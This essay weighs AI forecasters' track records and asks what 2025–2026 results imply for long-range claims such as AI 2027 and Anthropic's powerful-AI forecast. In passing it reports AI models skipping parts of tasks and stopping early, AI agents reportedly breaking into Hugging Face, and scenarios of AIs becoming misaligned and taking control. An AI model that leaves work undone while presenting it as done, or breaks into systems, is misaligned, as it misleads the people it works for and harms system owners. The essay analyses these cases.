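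In 1999, Kurzweil made predictions about 2009 and 2019, and volunteers later graded both sets. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that the predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between right and wrong, while more than half of those for 2019 were strongly wrong. This is rare direct evidence that one technology forecaster was much less accurate about the second decade than the first. It would have been a mistake in 2009 to trust his predictions for 2019 as much as his record for 2009 seemed to justify.

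Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by assuming that exponential growth would continue or speed up in almost everything. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year. Luu puts the real annual increase at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu also says that semiconductor engineers already expected the fastest growth in computer performance to end, and that anyone who had asked them instead of fitting a curve would have known this. This is a good reason for caution in extending AI trends to 2040, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts for the next year or two, since trends usually break only occasionally.

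Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had looked at a different group, the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and judged that the record of futurists was "fine". Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%, and many of the predictions were made 30 years or more ahead. According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, Luu replied that the record is quite bad overall and that this counts against current attempts to plan for the far future.

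The two disagree partly because there is no agreed standard for a good record. Getting half of Asimov's predictions right is extraordinary if a well-informed reader in the 1960s would have given each one a 10% chance, but poor if the reader would have given each one 60%. Karnofsky thought many of the correct predictions were far from obvious, and he may be right, but nobody wrote down the probabilities at the time. Neither grading shows whether futurists who did well over a few years also did well over several decades.

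### Why AI has been an exception

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". By November 2026, specialized AI systems were forecasting elections, wars and other standard subjects as well as the best humans. But every year, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated how fast AI would progress. General forecasting skill has therefore been a poor guide to accuracy about AI, even a year ahead.

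Some of the experts don't think there is a problem, because a good forecaster will sometimes be wrong and the AI misses share causes. But this gets harder to believe each year, because the forecasters can see the previous year's results before they answer again. If their forecasts were equally likely to be too slow or too fast in any year, they would be too slow four years in a row only about 6% of the time.

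Another explanation is that forecasters have learned habits that suit short-term questions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that the rule "things will change more slowly than you think" helps people score well on questions that close in a few months. They may not realize how much of their success comes from this rule, or notice when they reach a subject where it fails. Sempere adds that there has been relatively little technological upheaval lately, so forecasters may have adapted to calm conditions.

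He gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Someone who says 2% every year is exactly right. Someone who says 0% will have a better record until the catastrophe happens, and after 20 years there is still a 67% chance that it hasn't. Anyone choosing forecasters by their records will probably choose the person who is wrong.

The 2022 tournament gives some support to the idea that forecasters have learned the wrong habits, because simply extending trends beat most individuals. Superforecasters may also have known too little about AI. Most people who read the news have some idea of how elections and wars go, but in 2022 few people outside the field had followed language models closely, and many took the recent progress for hype. If that was the main problem, superforecasters should improve as they learn more. But a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation,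 because the specialists assigned the observed results an average probability of only 24.6% and, as Todd found, AI experts still underestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and 2026.

Sempere suspects a deeper problem, because Bayes' rule works only if the truth is among the possibilities a person considers, and with AI it often hasn't been. He notes that most observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, didn't foresee that large language models would become the leading approach. A forecaster who never considered language models in 2015 couldn't have given them a suitable probability, however carefully they used the evidence. The problem affects both the fast and the slow view, and it gets worse over longer periods because there is more time for something nobody considered to happen.

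Forecasts about AI also depend on which good forecasters someone asks. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, which expects much larger changes from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the two groups would probably still disagree widely if they answered the same questions, and suggested that Samotsvety might have spent longer on the questions and known more about the technology. The claim that "the best forecasters aren't worried about AI" was therefore never quite true, since it relied on one group of forecasters and someone with the opposite view could have cited the other.

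Skill can also fail to carry over from one type of question to another, even over the same time horizon. Alexander reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the election. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander interviewed expected only gradual improvement. Many long-range claims about AI are also conditional, such as claims about what would happen if a company built a superintelligence, or if governments delayed one. To measure the difference, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody will know for some time whether results from a game apply to the real world.

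### Trusting a particular person

Readers usually follow individual forecasters, such as Kokotajlo, rather than superforecasters or specialists as a group. Kokotajlo made his reputation with "What 2026 Looks Like". Besides the successes Alexander praised, Nardo credits Kokotajlo with predicting that chatbots would develop into agents, that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations, and that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant.

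How impressive a successful scenario is depends partly on how many people wrote one. Suppose that forecasting AI five years ahead is pure luck, and that any writer has a 2% chance of producing a scenario this good. If three people wrote scenarios, there is only a 6% chance that at least one would succeed, so a success would be a strong sign that skill exists. If 50 people wrote them, the chance is 64%, so readers in 2026 would probably have a successful scenario to admire even if no one had any skill.

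Nobody seems to have counted the scenarios from around 2021. Kokotajlo wrote his for a workshop on writing them, so there were at least a few others, though hardly anyone mentions those now. The 2% is also a guess, and it could be far too high given how specific some of his predictions were. But many of them depended on larger models continuing to get more useful, so a writer who assumed that would have got several right together. Nardo similarly attributes some people's good records to taking steadily rising graphs seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction.

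*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill than his 2021 post because he was already famous for that post by April 2025. Readers had picked him before the results came in, so it doesn't matter how many other scenarios from 2021 were forgotten. The record of *AI 2027* so far is good but less striking than that of the 2021 post, as one would expect if the first success came from real skill and some luck.

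The selection problem also applies to forecasters who expect slow AI progress. Many people expressed a range of doubts about AI in 2021, and readers now remember the doubts that turned out to be right, such as those about unreliable agents, more often than the mistaken claims that language models would never do mathematics.

Nardo also wouldn't extend these records very far because people earned them when the future of AI depended mostly on the technology. Nardo thinks it now depends more on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture, where the same people have done worse and where extending a graph often doesn't work. If this is right, their accuracy could stop carrying over within a few years, well before 2050. This argument weakens confident claims about how governments will respond to superintelligence, as well as confident claims that institutions will be too slow to change.

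Past errors can also be a reason to trust someone less. In 2022, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people worried about AI were deferring too much to Yudkowsky, given his older forecasts. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by about 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. A couple of years later, he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Critics replied that Garfinkel had focused on the failures, and that Yudkowsky had long ago rejected what he believed at that age. Some also thought Yudkowsky deserved a lot of credit for taking the risk from AI seriously many years before most experts.

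The critics are right that a list of failures isn't a track record, just as a list of hits isn't. Establishing one would require collecting all of Yudkowsky's forecasts, including the Olympiad bet, and comparing them with what other people expected at the time. But one of Garfinkel's examples, the forecast that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone, is much closer to Yudkowsky's current claim about AI than most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026, such as benchmark scores.

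Nobody can build a good record by forecasting human extinction, since a correct forecast leaves no one to grade it. Failed forecasts still count against the forecaster, but only by a limited amount. If Yudkowsky's "by default" meant a 70% chance of extinction by 2010, humanity's survival favors a forecaster who put the chance near zero over Yudkowsky by about 3.3 to 1. How much that should reduce trust in his current claims about AI depends on how much he still relies on his reasoning at 20, which his critics and defenders dispute.

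## Which long-range claims the near-term results test

The fast view and the slow view each combine several claims, and a forecasting record can support one claim without supporting the rest. The race ending of AI 2027 requires AI to match top experts soon, improve itself very quickly after that, end up with aims its makers didn't intend, and be able to take control. Someone who holds the slow view may reject only one of these claims, or may mainly expect the economy to absorb AI slowly.

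### Why faster progress can leave a disagreement as it was

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to superhuman AI by 2035, and a 10% chance to catastrophe if it arrives. Their probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. If AI then progresses faster than expected and they double the first figure to 60%, their probability of catastrophe rises to 6%.

A skeptic also starts at 30% for superhuman AI, but gives catastrophe only a 0.1% chance if it arrives. The same news raises the skeptic's overall probability of catastrophe from 0.03% to 0.06%. Both people's probabilities have doubled, so the first person's is still a hundred times the skeptic's. That ratio would remain the same if superhuman AI arrived, when their probabilities would be 10% and 0.1%.

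Raising a probability from 30% to 60% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, more than most single results in the AI forecasting record provide. All of that evidence bore on the step the two people already agreed on. The groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk were in much the same position.

The two steps may be connected, though. If superhuman AI comes sooner, researchers have less time to make it safe, so the worried person might also raise the 10% to 15%, for a total of 9%. That adjustment is reasonable, but it rests on an argument about how long safety research takes, and benchmark scores don't test that argument.

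### Matching top experts

Most of the scorecards for 2025 and 2026 are directly relevant to when AI will match top experts. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 the best AIs often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures.

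Wiblin also gives reasons to be cautious about the time horizons. The tasks are cleanly specified, and AI companies can train heavily on work that a computer can check. The people who set the human times were new to the software, and someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. A 50% success rate also combines very different results across tasks. METR's rule of thumb is that the AI always succeeds at about a third of such tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest, so giving it more attempts helps only with the middle group.

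Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found the same gap when he tried to automate large projects in early 2026. He reports in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) that AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two huge software projects. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days and a bit over a week of progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software work to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are around 20 times as long.

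The near-term results strongly support the claim that AI will soon match experts at work a computer can check. TED-AI also has to match them at work that depends on judgment, where Greenblatt thinks AI is improving substantially more slowly.

### How fast AI improves itself

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is the closest thing so far to a direct test of self-improvement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to cause a doubling:

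1. An AI's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
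3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough guess for the speed-up needed by now is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12x in informal polls, which is surprisingly close. But people may be bad at judging this. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that even a 7x speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. By the same calculation, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 10–12% faster.

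The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's whole effect, because the survey compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher. Lines of code aren't a reliable measure either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026 and adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

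How much the acceleration counts against the slow view depends on its cause. Erdil doubted that AI could speed up AI research much without far more hardware. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out compute for experiments, which a company would expand once its researchers became more productive. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make progress about 1.24 times as fast, and Erdil would be partly right. A doubling of the pace of progress is also far short of the tenfold acceleration that he gave a 10% chance of happening within a decade. The result favors the fast view that AI can speed up its own development, but how strongly depends on data Anthropic hasn't published.

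### Keeping AI's aims in line with human intent

In 2026, AI models often didn't do what people asked. Greenblatt found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would skip large parts of a task, and he had to design his software around this. Later models still tended to stop too early. This is everyday misalignment, and it was expected both by people who fear hostile AI and by people who consider misalignment an ordinary engineering problem. If the first group had given it a 95% chance and the second 90%, seeing it would favor the first group's view by less than 1.06 to 1.

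AI agents belonging to OpenAI also hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This is probably stronger evidence, since fewer people would have predicted it. But an AI can break into a computer system during a badly controlled task without having any long-term goal of its own. Lifland told AXRP that in AI 2027 the AIs gradually become "more coherently misaligned", until they actively hold goals different from those of humans. An AI that skips half of its assignment is weak evidence that later AIs will develop such goals.

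Reassuring results are also weak evidence about long-range claims. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low. Someone who expects a takeover by superintelligence would have agreed too, so the finding doesn't favor either side.

Kokotajlo did make one near-term forecast about this subject in 2021. He predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by doing something treacherous, and that people would argue about the confusing results. He and Collier both count this as a success in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had also suggested a control, which was to see whether people could talk a chatbot into endorsing a particular religion. If they could, its willingness to press a button that kills everyone might not mean much. He tried this briefly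 with ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that the evidence would be hard to interpret, but that doesn't help decide who is right about alignment.

### Taking control

The scorecards don't directly test whether AI could take control from humans. Mowshowitz separates several dates that people tend to treat as one, including when AI gains an ability, when it changes the physical world, when humans can no longer alter the outcome, and when AI is visibly in charge. Benchmarks and METR's report are about abilities. Someone can expect those abilities very soon and still think people would keep control of power stations, armies and factories.

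In a 2021 post, Kokotajlo predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and he agrees that he overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories. This miss is more relevant here than most of his hits, because the speed of physical construction matters a great deal in the race ending of AI 2027, where robots build more robots from 2028. Collier suggested to him that people who expect AI soon tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo used to believe this and now calls it a myth. He said that chip factories were only one example and that he hadn't predicted humanoid robots everywhere. That's fair, and a single miss is not much evidence, but this one concerns a step that the takeover story needs, unlike a correct forecast of coding scores.

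Some people have now given dates for an AI takeover. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This warning is hard to grade because it doesn't give a probability. If it means a 10% chance, a year without a takeover will be very weak evidence against it.

### How fast the economy absorbs AI

Revenue is the most direct evidence on adoption. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, and Wiblin calculates that if its recent growth continued, the company would be as large as the world economy in early 2028. That won't happen, but customers are clearly finding uses for AI. The price of renting a 2022 NVIDIA chip had risen by half since December, even though much better chips were available. Wiblin thinks the argument that AI is useless is no longer tenable.

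Narayanan and Kapoor never made that argument. They expect organizations to need decades to reorganize around AI, and two years of results can't confirm or refute that. Much of the recent growth came from programmers, who can adopt a new tool in an afternoon, so it is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or courts will adopt AI. Data-center spending may be a better test. Wiblin puts it at about $600 billion for 2026 and estimates that the companies need roughly that much revenue a year to earn a good return. If they reach that revenue within a few years, AI will probably have spread well beyond software, and Narayanan and Kapoor should then expect faster adoption. If the companies fall short, the view that AI's abilities will advance quickly could still be correct.

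In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026. The real number is higher, and he thinks he slightly underestimated adoption. He also predicted that AI would not have raised GDP by then, so the lack of a large effect doesn't count against him.

### Whether early accuracy supports the later part of AI 2027

Soon after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo told a reader that it felt more speculative to him than his 2021 post had when he wrote it. The 2021 post forecast fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities. AI 2027 follows the same pattern for about two years, "then the intelligence explosion starts and things go wild". He said it would be a huge achievement if the scenario looked as accurate in 2029 as his 2021 post looked in 2025.

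Alexander, in his announcement for Astral Codex Ten, nonetheless used the 2021 post as a reason to take the whole scenario seriously. The best argument for doing so is that the same reasoning produced the scenario's early and later parts. Kokotajlo told Collier that he used a very similar method for both works, starting from the present, guessing what would come next, and then continuing from that guess. The early chapters of AI 2027 depend on a view of how companies turn computing power and coding agents into better AI, and the later chapters apply the same view to stronger agents. If that view had been badly wrong, the predictions for the first two years should have been less accurate. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from the fall of 2025, argues more modestly that the early hits make it unwarranted to dismiss the scenario, while acknowledging that these were the easiest predictions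 to verify.

Tadepalli argues the opposite about METR's evidence. The AI 2027 team's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so any sign of faster AI research moves its forecast for TED-AI earlier. Many people who forecast later dates reject this link. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which faster AI research can't supply. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about the link.

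A similar objection applies to the feedback loop. In AI 2027, unassisted humans would take around five years to get from superhuman coders to superhuman researchers, but the AIs do it in months because they multiply the speed of research. The trends available in April 2025 came almost entirely from a period when humans did the work, so a forecaster could extend them perfectly and still not know how strong the loop would be.

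The objection about the loop is weaker now than it was in 2025, because METR's report suggests that the loop has started. That makes the scenario's path to SAR more believable than its early hits alone did. Tadepalli's objection to the step after SAR still stands. Forecasting one stage at a time also lets errors build up. If each of five stages has an 80% chance of being roughly right when the previous one was, the chance that all five are roughly right is only 33%.

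### Long-range claims that come due in 2027

A few claims that seemed long-range in 2025 are now near-term forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Suppose the fast view gives it 50% and the slow view 2%. If TED-AI arrives by then, the result favors the fast view by 25 to 1, and a reader who started at even odds should give the fast view 96%. If it doesn't, the result favors the slow view by about 2 to 1, and the reader's credence in the fast view should fall to 34%.

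Few earlier questions were nearly as informative. If the fast view's probabilities are right, this question provides about 1.8 bits of evidence on average, as much as around 35 independent questions on which the two views gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

The outcome could also be mixed, with AI taking over AI research but not other expert work. The table compares the fast view with the view of someone who shares Tadepalli's doubt about the step after SAR. The probabilities are invented and are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down.

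| By the end of 2027 | Fast view | Doubts the step after SAR | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR and TED-AI | 50% | 3% | 17 for the fast view |
| SAR only | 10% | 27% | 2.7 for the doubter |
| Neither | 40% | 70% | 1.75 for the doubter |

If SAR arrives without TED-AI, the result would strongly support the fast view on when AI takes over AI research, and many people will probably call it a triumph for that view. But it would count against the fast view on what happens next, and more heavily than if neither had arrived. That evidence against the fast view would be weaker if SAR arrived only in December, since TED-AI would hardly have had time to follow.

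### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic made one of the boldest forecasts that come due in 2027. In a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the US government, the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt tried to make this checkable in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AIs obviously couldn't do any of these things:

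- carry out AI research with virtually no human help
- do virtually all the remote scientific research at a given company, in most fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of being right. He wanted to test it before July 2027, but Anthropic had published few forecasts for the time before then. So he compressed the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to 60% of its length and worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right.

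| Date | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | What AIs can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |
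| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row. He also wrote down how he would react to different outcomes. For example, if the June row came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%.

Events in 2026 mostly fell between the two forecasts. Greenblatt had estimated that AIs' time horizons on a company's own tasks are about half as long as on METR's. The 12 to 24 hours they had reached on METR's tasks by July would then correspond to 6 to 12 hours inside a company. He had expected about that for December, so progress was several months ahead of his forecast, but far behind the two weeks in the June row. On software that is easy to check, AIs were ahead of both forecasts, because they had already done months' worth of work by March. Nobody can grade the forecasts of engineers' speed, which Greenblatt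 had warned might be hard to settle, because estimates for the fall range from about 1.3 to 12.

The prediction in the December row looks likely to fail, since METR found that in October AI still needed human help to contribute much to the most important parts of training. Part of Anthropic's description has come true, because AI has proved unsolved theorems, which Amodei included in his list of what powerful AI could do.

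Greenblatt had written down his expectations, so he could see where he had gone wrong. By March 2026 he had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. He had also expected AI companies to have annualized revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached that total ten months early.

Anthropic's forecast can still come true, but part of the period it covers has passed. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and reasoned that at least half of that probability must fall before October 2026. Powerful AI didn't arrive by then. If exactly half of the probability fell before that date, and nothing else had changed, the remaining probability would be 25% out of 75%, or one in three.

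How much a miss in July 2027 should count against Anthropic depends on what probability the company had in mind. If it meant a 50% chance, a miss would favor Greenblatt's 6% by about 1.9 to 1. But in its submission to the government, Anthropic said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If that meant a 25% chance, a miss would favor Greenblatt by just 1.25 to 1. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by publishing a probability before the deadline.
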